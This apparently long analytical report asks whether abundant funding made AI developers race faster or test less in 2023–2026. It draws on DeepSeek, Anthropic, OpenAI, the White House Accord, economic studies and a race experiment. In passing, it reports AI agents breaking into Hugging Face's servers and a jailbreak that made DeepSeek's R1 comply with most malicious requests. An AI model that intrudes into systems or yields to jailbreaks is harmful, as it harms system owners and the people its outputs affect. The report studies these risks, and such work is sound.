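| 2024 | 16.8 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| 2026 | 22.5 | 35.1 | – | – |

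Chinese start-ups raised more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. DeepSeek ($7.4 billion), TikTok's owner ByteDance ($3 billion), StepFun ($2.5 billion) and Moonshot ($2 billion) together accounted for 42% of the second quarter's total. Zhipu and MiniMax raised about $1.2 billion between them in Hong Kong in January. By June, Zhipu's market value was $95 billion.

Much of DeepSeek's money came from Liang and state-backed investors rather than from ordinary speculative capital. Liang put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang, and a state AI fund also invested. DeepSeek then raised nearly $16 billion in the autumn, again partly from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The price was still speculative. Dolphin Research put it at about 75 times DeepSeek's annual revenue, while Anthropic's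 investors paid about 22 times.

DeepSeek's releases didn't clearly speed up. It released a preview of V4 in April, between four and five months after V3.2, and V4.1-Flash in September, after a similar gap. TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) reported a July date for the official V4, but DeepSeek released V4 Pro on August 13. Including V4 Pro and an October update of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek had three releases in 65 days, but these were smaller steps, and the company must have begun some of the work before it had the money.

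DeepSeek also raised its prices in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). If investors' money had been paying for a price war, one would expect the opposite. (The October update did make a typical agent task cheaper, at 1.3 yuan instead of 3.3, but it did this by using fewer tokens and reusing stored ones.)

The rest of the industry seems to have slowed after the second quarter. Dolphin Research saw few significant Chinese releases in the two to three months after Kimi K3 and expected a cluster of launches in October and November. A few months is too short a period to judge the effect of the new money.

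Spending plans changed much more than releases. In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, whereas it had used 2,048 chips for V3. DeepSeek meant to spend its autumn funding on model training, computing and hiring, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

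### Money that can't buy enough chips

The Huawei chips would cost about $2.6 billion, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek raised in the autumn. DeepSeek could afford several times as many, but delivery of the first 160,000 will take at least 18 months. By one industry estimate, those chips are about 40% of a year's production. Huawei's chairman has said the company will supply as many as it can make.

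The 950DT performs about half as many operations a second as an H100 at the low precision now common in training. The whole order would therefore equal about 80,000 H100s, or less than 5% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Huawei's figures imply that a cluster of 16,000 chips would break down roughly every 19 hours, and DeepSeek would have to restart training from a saved copy each time. DeepSeek hopes to begin pretraining on these chips by the end of 2026, but Dolphin Research doesn't expect full results before 2028.

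The scarcity of chips limits what the Chinese case can show about the effect of money. Liang had enough money in 2024 but lacked chips, and the same was true on a larger scale in 2026. If DeepSeek's releases don't speed up in 2027, the export controls may be the reason. Moonshot is a better company to watch because it can use new funding to rent chips within months.

### Whether scarcity meant less safety testing

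Chinese developers publish less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against unsafe AI development, graded eight developers in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. OpenAI and Anthropic got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Zhipu and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. None of the three Chinese developers had published a safety framework like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

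But xAI and Meta, which had far more money than Zhipu or DeepSeek, also got about a D. The grades also reward publishing documents, so a company that tests privately scores badly.

Tests found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tried a common jailbreak on an updated version of R1. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The department also promotes American AI abroad, so it isn't neutral, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to bias.

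DeepSeek published its own safety results for R1 in *Nature* that same month, almost eight months after releasing the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o was also late, but it came out much sooner after that model's release. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public in China. A 2024 technical standard calls for checking a model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions and getting acceptable results on 90%. These rules deal mostly with banned political content, discrimination and privacy, not with whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. A Chinese developer can therefore spend weeks on compliance without learning much about the most serious dangers.

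Some Chinese researchers do study those dangers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested American and Chinese models for risks such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and found that none had crossed its "red lines". The models were already public, so the results could not affect their release.

Lack of money doesn't explain the thin testing very well. DeepSeek could afford hundreds of experiments for V3, and a few weeks of safety tests would have cost little by comparison. The reported plans for its autumn funding didn't include safety. Being behind may matter more, since the weak teams cut corners in one version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model. A company six months behind may also reason that if American models with the same abilities haven't caused a disaster, its own probably won't. That reasoning is weaker when anyone can download the model and remove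 its safeguards.

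## Whether secure funding lets developers slow down

DeepSeek could have afforded more safety tests than it ran, so money alone doesn't make a developer careful, but a shortage of it may still make a developer careless. If so, investors who keep a developer well funded make it less likely to rush, and a funding crash could make the race more dangerous.

### Why a company short of cash may take more risks

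A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has little reason to care about harm beyond that point. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a developer $100 million in sales and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The tests prevent $500 million of damage on average, so they are worth doing. But a developer worth $1 billion expects to save only $10 million by testing, so it releases the model. A developer worth $100 billion would have to pay for the whole accident, so it waits. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this incentive in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

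By this argument, the high valuations of 2026 gave developers more to lose and should have made them more careful, provided that courts would hold them liable. The effect is weaker for the worst disasters. If an accident did $50 trillion of damage, even a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for only 3% of it.

A company close to insolvency also gives less weight to the future, because it may not survive. Gan's model leaves out bankruptcy, but a monthly chance of failure works much like a higher discount rate. With three labs, a secure lab in that model delays another month only if doing so reduces the danger by about 8.3%. If the lab also had a 2% chance of running out of money each month, that threshold would rise to about 14.3%. Secure funding would remove those 6 extra points, but not the 7.5 points that come from competition for the prize.

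### Why spare cash may buy more speed

Managers can spend spare money on expansion instead of caution. The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986) that managers with more cash than good projects tend to expand their companies anyway. AI developers can always expand by running more experiments or hiring more researchers. OpenAI's testers were complaining about a lack of resources two weeks after the company arranged to raise $40 billion.

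A developer that worries about safety may still choose speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says this works better for the company in the lead, and acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. A company that believes the strategy works better from the lead has a reason to spend on staying ahead, however secure its funding is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's safety standards are too low to justify racing to spread them.

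Theory doesn't settle the matter, because larger budgets can reduce or increase the risk depending on how many developers there are.

### Evidence from airlines, factories and product recalls

Economists have studied whether companies in other industries neglect safety when money is short. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared their profits with their later accidents. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the pattern was stronger among the smaller ones. An operating margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with roughly 5% fewer accidents. The effect is modest, and Rose could not rule out that bad management caused both the low profits and the accidents.

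In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013), Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios compared airlines in financial distress with airlines in bankruptcy, when a court protects a company from its creditors. Quality, measured by lost luggage and late flights, fell when an airline was in distress but was better in bankruptcy. Distressed airlines also cut their fares to bring in money quickly. The difference in quality suggests that the pressure to pay creditors matters more than being short of money.

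The best causal evidence comes from Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, who linked injury records from American workplaces to their owners' finances in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. To separate the effect of money from that of management, they studied windfalls, including a 2004 tax break on foreign profits that companies brought home. Injuries fell at companies that gained cash this way, although their management had not changed.

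In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017), Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam similarly found that American companies with more debt had more product recalls, and more serious ones.

In *Perils and Profits* (2013), Peter Madsen found that US airlines were most likely to have accidents when their profits were close to their targets, and had fewer when profits were far below target. A company close to a financial target may be more tempted to cut corners on safety than one far below it. That would fit the short safety tests before some large AI funding rounds, when developers had a valuation to reach but were not facing bankruptcy.

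### What carries over to AI developers

Safety work at an AI developer is like maintenance at an airline in that the company pays for it now and benefits later, if at all. Managers who need cash this month therefore have the same reason to postpone safety work as they would to postpone maintenance.

But these studies mostly compare companies that are short of money with ones that have enough, and the leading AI developers have plenty. After its share sale, Anthropic could have paid its bills for about four years if it didn't grow. Neither Rose nor Cohn and Wardlaw measured anything comparable to giving such a company another $50 billion. The results apply better to a start-up with one year of cash, or to a developer that can't meet its computing commitments.

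Airlines also don't win the whole market by moving first. An AI developer that delays loses its position as well as money, and investors can't replace a lost lead as easily as lost revenue. Finally, airline accidents and workplace injuries are common enough to count, whereas a developer that neglects the risk of a rare catastrophe can have a perfect safety record until one happens.

### An experiment with two racing companies

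In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) directly tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each person to run a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they were tied.

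A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For a game of nine rounds, the average length, the rules imply these average scores for a player who chooses Unsafe every time:

| Maximum risk | Opponent always Safe | Opponent always Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
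| 10% | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 12 | 7 |

A player who always chooses Safe earns 59 points against an opponent who does the same, and 5 against one who always chooses Unsafe. At the two higher risks, 59 points is more than an always-Unsafe player earns by beating an always-Safe one. But a player who knows that the opponent will always choose Unsafe does better by choosing Unsafe too, even when the risk is 90%.

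The experiment did not support the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. (Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often.)

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

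The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis omits the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fear of falling behind may well drive unsafe choices, but this experiment provides stronger evidence that one player's unsafe choice makes the other more likely to choose Unsafe.

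Falling behind also differs from lacking money. Nobody in the experiment could go bankrupt or spend points on going faster. Players who were behind had usually earned fewer points too, because choosing Unsafe earned more, so the results can't separate the effect of being behind from the effect of having fewer points. Outside the laboratory, a developer's position in the race often doesn't match its finances. Meta was behind the leaders in 2026 and had far more income than any start-up, while OpenAI led the field in early 2023 and depended on Microsoft's money.

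If a shortage of money makes developers careless, investors should be able to make any of them more careful by funding it. But if falling behind makes developers careless, a record funding round for the leader could make its rivals more careless, because they would expect to fall further behind.

### A company designed to be free of customers

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's start-up, is the clearest attempt to use investors' money to give a developer more time. When its founders announced it in June 2024, they said that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". SSI had no customers to lose by holding back a release, and 30 months after the announcement it still hadn't released a model.

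In the same announcement, however, SSI's founders said they planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Without customers, the company doesn't need to release models often, but it still has a reason to build superintelligence first.

Sutskever has also become less sure that releasing nothing is safer. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said he saw more value in letting people see powerful AI before it becomes superintelligent. He still thought it was good to avoid daily market competition. SSI publishes almost nothing about its work, so outsiders can't tell whether it has been careful.

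### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic gave up sales at least twice by holding back a model. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, saying later that it wanted more safety testing and feared starting a race. It could afford to wait because it had raised $580 million that April. A rival product, ChatGPT, came out in November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, though it wasn't running out of money. This suggests that funding made the delay possible but that its length depended on competition.

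In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, and promised them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic had raised $30 billion two months earlier. A start-up with six months of cash could hardly have afforded such a release.

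Money probably wasn't the main reason, though. Anthropic led its competitors in AI hacking ability, so it lost little by waiting. Large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might have had to limit access anyway. It also kept releasing other models, including Opus 4.7 the same month. Developers evidently don't need billions to hold back a model, since OpenAI had very little money by later standards when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the risk of misuse.

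### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The leading developers had more money than ever when several of their chief executives said that AI should advance more slowly. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

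He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. By 2026, he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among democratic countries and their developers, and an agreement with authoritarian governments.

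Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei also wanted the US government to let competitors discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for that (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), and he soon said that the company was working with Anthropic and Google (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*).

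Anthropic's case counts against the idea that secure funding is enough to let a developer slow down. The company had plenty of money, and its chief executive was convinced that AI was advancing too fast. Yet he argued that slowing down required coordination, partly so that companies would not sacrifice their commercial advantage, a problem that more money would not have solved.

Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The split only partly fits the idea that secure funding lets developers slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX had each raised at least $65 billion in a single round or offering that year, while AI spending was draining Meta's cash flow. But Meta was still very profitable, and because it was trying to catch up, it had an obvious reason to oppose a slowdown.

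### OpenAI's postponed listing

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman said OpenAI would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This reasoning is plausible, because public companies report results every quarter and their shares can fall sharply if a product is late. A private company can disappoint its investors less visibly.

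Postponing its public offering spared OpenAI from impatient shareholders but left it dependent on a private funding round that it couldn't fill. It may therefore have had less freedom to wait than if it had listed successfully. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, because investors' doubts about the price would also have made an offering risky.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

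1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Trump had pushed back against calls for new safety rules and that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

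The accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI. Gan argues that it therefore won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Better audits could reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety, but Gan's model suggests that much of the risk would remain. If three racing labs each raised the share of computing power they devote to safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. In the same comparison, a common rule on speed brings the risk down to 4%.

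The gain from extra safety research is small because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Five times as much computing makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, and the labs are still racing while they learn. Nobody has tested the assumptions behind these numbers, but the numbers show why a developer could spend generously on safety out of its spare cash and remain almost as dangerous, since money can't easily replace the months the developer loses by hurrying.

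### What the companies did next

The calls for restraint had no visible effect on releases that autumn. OpenAI announced a new personal assistant and other products on the day of the accord. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and Fable 5.2 48 days after that, which matched its median gap between releases that year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The developers must have started work on some of these models before September, and pacing was supposed to slow the growth of capabilities, not necessarily releases. But Fable 5.2 was better than the existing trend predicted.

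Anthropic let outside evaluators in, and on November 30 it announced two delays. It would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei proposed a law requiring the same kind of wait for at least 60 to 90 days. He still rejected a pause, and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

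Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these steps would gain, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Step | Median delay |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
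| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

The pretraining delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay's effect. The estimates for the waits assume that the company continues them throughout the period of fastest progress, but Anthropic called its 14 days an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

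The order of events gives the slack argument some support. Anthropic had committed itself only to evaluators before it closed the largest share offering on record, and it announced these steps ten days later. But it may have needed the time to work out a policy. Postponing a training run may also have cost it little, since a company short of computing power can use the freed chips to serve customers.

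Anthropic's new shareholders didn't seem to regard six weeks as a serious loss. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. However, one morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the prospect of a law that also slowed Anthropic's rivals.

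## How the effect of financing on racing could be measured

Anthropic delayed a training run soon after its record share offering, but Amodei had already been calling for slower progress, so the delay might have happened without the offering. Most of the evidence on money and racing has the same weakness. Funding and the pace of AI development both rose from 2023 to 2026, but they could have done so even if money had no effect on pace.

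### Why funding and pace rise together

A technical breakthrough can raise both investment and the number of models developers release. When OpenAI showed in September 2024 how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, other developers had something new to build and investors had a new reason to buy shares. Suppose investors supply $200 billion and developers release six models in a quarter with a breakthrough, compared with $100 billion and three models in an ordinary quarter. The breakthrough might account for all three additional releases, in which case developers would still release only three models if investors supplied $200 billion in an ordinary quarter. Someone who saw only the totals would attribute the additional releases to the extra $100 billion.

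Racing can also attract money. Developers released several models after short safety tests in the weeks before a large funding round. If a launch helps a developer sell shares, the rush leads to the funding rather than resulting from it. Comparing each quarter's releases with the previous quarter's funding solves only part of this problem, because a developer that expects a round to close can start spending beforehand.

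Beliefs are the hardest cause to rule out. An investor and the head of an AI company may both decide to hurry because they read the same forecasts, and nobody measures such beliefs every quarter.

### A regression with developer and quarter effects

Economists would probably start with an equation like this one:

R(i,t) = β × F(i,t−1) + α(i) + γ(t) + ε(i,t)

R is a measure of racing for developer i in quarter t, such as the number of days outside testers had with its model. F is the money the developer received in the previous quarter, in billions of dollars. The study estimates β, the change in testing days associated with each additional billion dollars. A negative β means that more funding is associated with shorter tests.

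The developer effect, α, is a separate constant for each company. It removes lasting differences between companies, such as Google's wealth or Anthropic's attitude to safety, so the regression compares each company with itself at other times. The quarter effect, γ, removes whatever affected all the developers equally in a given quarter, such as a change in interest rates or a new training method they had all heard about. The error term, ε, is everything the equation doesn't explain, including breakthroughs at a single company, which can still bias the result.

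The quarter effect also removes some of the effect of financing, because a funding boom reaches many companies at once. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) had this problem in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, which studied how booms affect start-ups. They left out quarter effects and used three periods of six or seven years instead.

Racing makes the problem worse, because one developer's money can hurry another. Suppose an extra billion for a rival changes a developer's testing time by δ days. If T is the total raised by all developers, the rivals' funding is T − F, and the combined effect on the developer is:

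βF + δ(T − F) = (β − δ)F + δT

T is the same for every developer in a given quarter, so the quarter effect absorbs δT and the regression estimates only β − δ. If developers cut two days of testing for every $10 billion they raise themselves and two days for every $10 billion their rivals raise, the estimate is zero. A reader could mistake this for evidence that funding had no effect, even though it shortened testing at every developer.

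There are also very few developers. Five American companies over the 15 quarters from January 2023 to September 2026 give 75 observations, but each company tends to behave similarly from one quarter to the next, so the number of companies matters more than the number of quarters. Three of the five depended on outside investors, and there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five. Even if those three had the shortest average testing times, chance would produce the same split one time in ten, which is twice the rate that economists usually accept.

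Adding six Chinese developers, four of which depended on investors, would raise the number of possible splits from ten to 330. But the study would then also have to account for American export controls and Chinese safety rules, which affect the companies differently.

Testing times also vary a lot. The outside testers' times collected by the blogger miclchen have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about six days. A study comparing 12 models from times of plentiful money with 12 from times of scarce money would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about seven days, which is longer than some of the tests lasted. Detecting a three-day difference would take about 126 models in total, or roughly ten years of major releases by OpenAI and Anthropic at their 2026 pace.

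### How economists isolated the supply of capital

To show that funding causes an outcome, a researcher needs funding that varies for reasons unrelated to the recipient's prospects. Economists call the source of that variation an instrument. It must affect funding, and it must affect the outcome only through funding.

In 1979, the US Department of Labor clarified that pension funds could invest part of their money in venture capital, which let venture funds raise far more than before. *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) used this change to study patents in 20 American industries over three decades. Industries that received more venture capital produced significantly more patents. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital amounted to less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development, but it may have accounted for 8% of industrial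 innovations.

The 1979 rule was an imperfect instrument because Congress had cut the tax on capital gains the year before, and in 1982 it created an appeals court that turned out to favour patent holders. Comparing industries helps, since these changes affected all of them, though not necessarily to the same degree.

More investment can raise prices rather than increase activity. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, found that when investors put more money into venture funds, the funds paid higher prices for new investments. The effect remained after they controlled for the start-ups' characteristics and stock-market prices, and it was strongest in the states with the most venture capital. Higher prices didn't seem to go with greater success later. Some of the money investors put into AI may likewise have raised valuations, or the pay of a few hundred researchers, without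 adding much research.

Gompers and Lerner used money flowing into buyout funds as an instrument, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf later did something similar. Buyout funds buy established companies with steady profits, so their investors aren't betting on new technology. But pension funds and university endowments often set a single budget for buyout and venture funds. When that budget grows, start-ups get more money even if their ideas are no better.

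Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They compared a quarter in which many start-ups got their first funding (the 75th percentile) with a quiet one (the 25th). Start-ups from the busy quarter had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those from the quiet one. But among the start-ups that went public, those from the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

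Companies funded in booms failed more often but also had bigger successes, so investors were apparently taking larger gambles rather than just backing worse companies. Experienced investors also changed their behaviour in booms, so an influx of amateurs can't explain the whole result. The estimates grew larger when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier as their instrument. This is good evidence that abundant money changes which companies investors back, but it doesn't show that those companies hurry. Investors who are willing to gamble may also wait years for a product, as the backers of Safe Superintelligence have done.

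The American research boom of the 1990s is closer to the AI case. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) estimated how R&D at high-tech companies responded to their cash flow and to money from share sales. Both affected R&D at young companies but not at mature ones, and the effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom. If AI developers behave the same way, cheap capital should speed up OpenAI and Anthropic directly, and Google and Meta only by speeding up their rivals.

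A high share price can change a company's behaviour even if the company sells no shares. Dong, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2020) studied this in *Misvaluation and Corporate Inventiveness* using forced sales by mutual funds. When savers withdraw money from a fund, it has to sell some of its shares, which pushes down their prices for reasons unrelated to the companies. A manager who chooses what to sell may be getting rid of bad companies, so the researchers calculated how much each fund would have had to sell if it had sold some of every holding. They also left out funds that specialize in one industry, since savers might leave those because of news about the industry.

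Companies that escaped this selling pressure spent more on R&D. Their patents drew on a wider range of technologies and received more citations from later inventors. Dong and colleagues describe the most ambitious of these projects as "moon shots". The effects were stronger for companies whose shares changed hands often, which suggests that some managers were trying to please short-term shareholders.

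More than two-thirds of the effect on R&D did not come from raising money. Managers may have spent more because shareholders expected ambitious projects, or because they shared the shareholders' optimism. The split between fundraising and other channels is less certain than the overall effect, since it depends on measuring each channel correctly. But if something similar happens in AI, a regression on dollars raised would miss most of a boom's influence, and nearly all of its influence on Google, which could fund its AI work from profits.

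Patents and R&D budgets measure how active a company is but not how careful. A drug company, for example, could double its patents without shortening a single clinical trial. The studies of airlines and workplace injuries do measure care, but the companies in them were not racing to be first. Together, the studies make it likely that abundant capital increases activity and that financial distress harms safety. They do not show whether abundant capital makes well-funded rivals less careful, and economists have not answered that question for AI.

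### An instrument for AI developers

In *Do Stock Prices Influence Corporate Decisions?*, Campello and Graham (2007) studied manufacturers outside the technology industry during the technology bubble of the 1990s. This approach is useful because a bubble in another industry can raise a company's share price without improving its business. AI developers were at the centre of their own boom, so a similar study of them would need a change in their funding that was caused by something outside AI.

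Changes in the price of oil could help researchers measure how financing affects racing. Gulf state funds invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and they have more to invest when oil is expensive, provided that their countries can still export it. The price of oil has little to do with how good language models are. But it does affect what data centres pay for electricity, so it could change a developer's plans even if its funding stayed the same. Researchers would therefore have to compare developers that have Gulf investors with developers that pay similar energy prices but have no Gulf investors.

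### Four natural tests from 2022 to 2026

A natural test is an event that changes, or seems to change, the supply of money without anyone designing an experiment. The table shows what each position predicts for four such events.

| Event | If capital accelerates racing | If the expected prize drives racing | If plentiful capital dampens racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT appears while venture funding is low, November 2022 | a weak race until money returns | a race at once | a race at once, worst at developers short of cash |
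| Technology shares fall after DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | developers ease off | developers speed up because a rival is closer | developers that need investors speed up |
| US interest rates rise, September 2026 | borrowers slow down | no change | borrowers hurry |
| Investors favour Anthropic over OpenAI, late 2026 | OpenAI slows down compared with Anthropic | both carry on | OpenAI hurries and Anthropic takes more time |

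### The race after ChatGPT

The race began during a slump in venture capital, so a general glut of funding can't have started it. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing, Anthropic had released Claude, and Elon Musk had founded xAI.

Capital may still have mattered, because the launch of ChatGPT attracted it. Microsoft invested about $10 billion in OpenAI two months later, so money was not scarce for OpenAI, though it was for start-ups in general. ChatGPT also showed how large the rewards might be. There is little support, too, for the idea that scarcity causes haste, since Google had plenty of cash and still hurried.

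The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX almost provided a much better test. FTX supplied most of Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022, then filed for bankruptcy on November 11 of that year. The collapse had nothing to do with language models, and it left Anthropic without its richest backer. If nothing else had happened that winter, Claude's release in March 2023 would be evidence of how a developer reacts to losing a source of money. But ChatGPT came out 19 days after the bankruptcy, and either event could have persuaded Anthropic to release its model.

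### The fall in share prices after R1

Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Four of the five American frontier developers released new models in February. Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. His statement is more useful evidence than the February releases, because those models must have been nearly finished before R1 appeared.

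Developers didn't ease off, but they also didn't run short of money. KPMG counted nearly as much venture capital that quarter as in the quarter before. Without OpenAI's round, the total would have been about a third lower, so investors may have become more cautious about everyone else. Developers also learned from R1 that a rival was catching up, just as it frightened their shareholders. Even a long slump in share prices would therefore have been hard to interpret, because both the prize and a fear of losing investors would have made developers hurry.

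### The interest-rate rise of September 2026

The rate rise looks like a better test because its cause was largely outside AI. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* attributes the inflation behind it to soaring energy prices. The rise wasn't entirely independent of AI, though, since the Federal Reserve also described capital investment as robust, according to Xinhua, and data centres were a large part of that investment.

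OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models six days after the decision and their next flagship models in November. Anthropic also sold more shares than any company before it. More expensive financing appears to have changed nothing, as we would expect if the prize explanation were correct.

But the change was small. If investors who had demanded 10% a year demanded 10.25% instead, a price based on a developer's value in five years would drop by only 1.1%. Borrowing also wasn't very expensive after inflation, since the new policy rate was barely above the 3.7% inflation that Federal Reserve officials expected for 2026. A longer period of high rates may still provide a test, as *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that no cuts were expected through 2027. The White House Accord and the developers' own calls to slow down also came within weeks of the decision,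 so a study would have to separate their effects from those of interest rates.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

The most promising of the four tests, still under way, compares OpenAI and Anthropic. They sell similar products and faced the same interest rates, but Anthropic raised more than it needed while OpenAI couldn't fill its round. By early December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months and was about 20% below the company's own expectations.

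So far, the companies have behaved roughly as the third position predicts. Anthropic announced two delays after its share sale, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Some early testers disliked the newer model. Rushing could explain this, but a research idea that didn't work could explain it equally well. OpenAI must also have begun the model before its investors hesitated.

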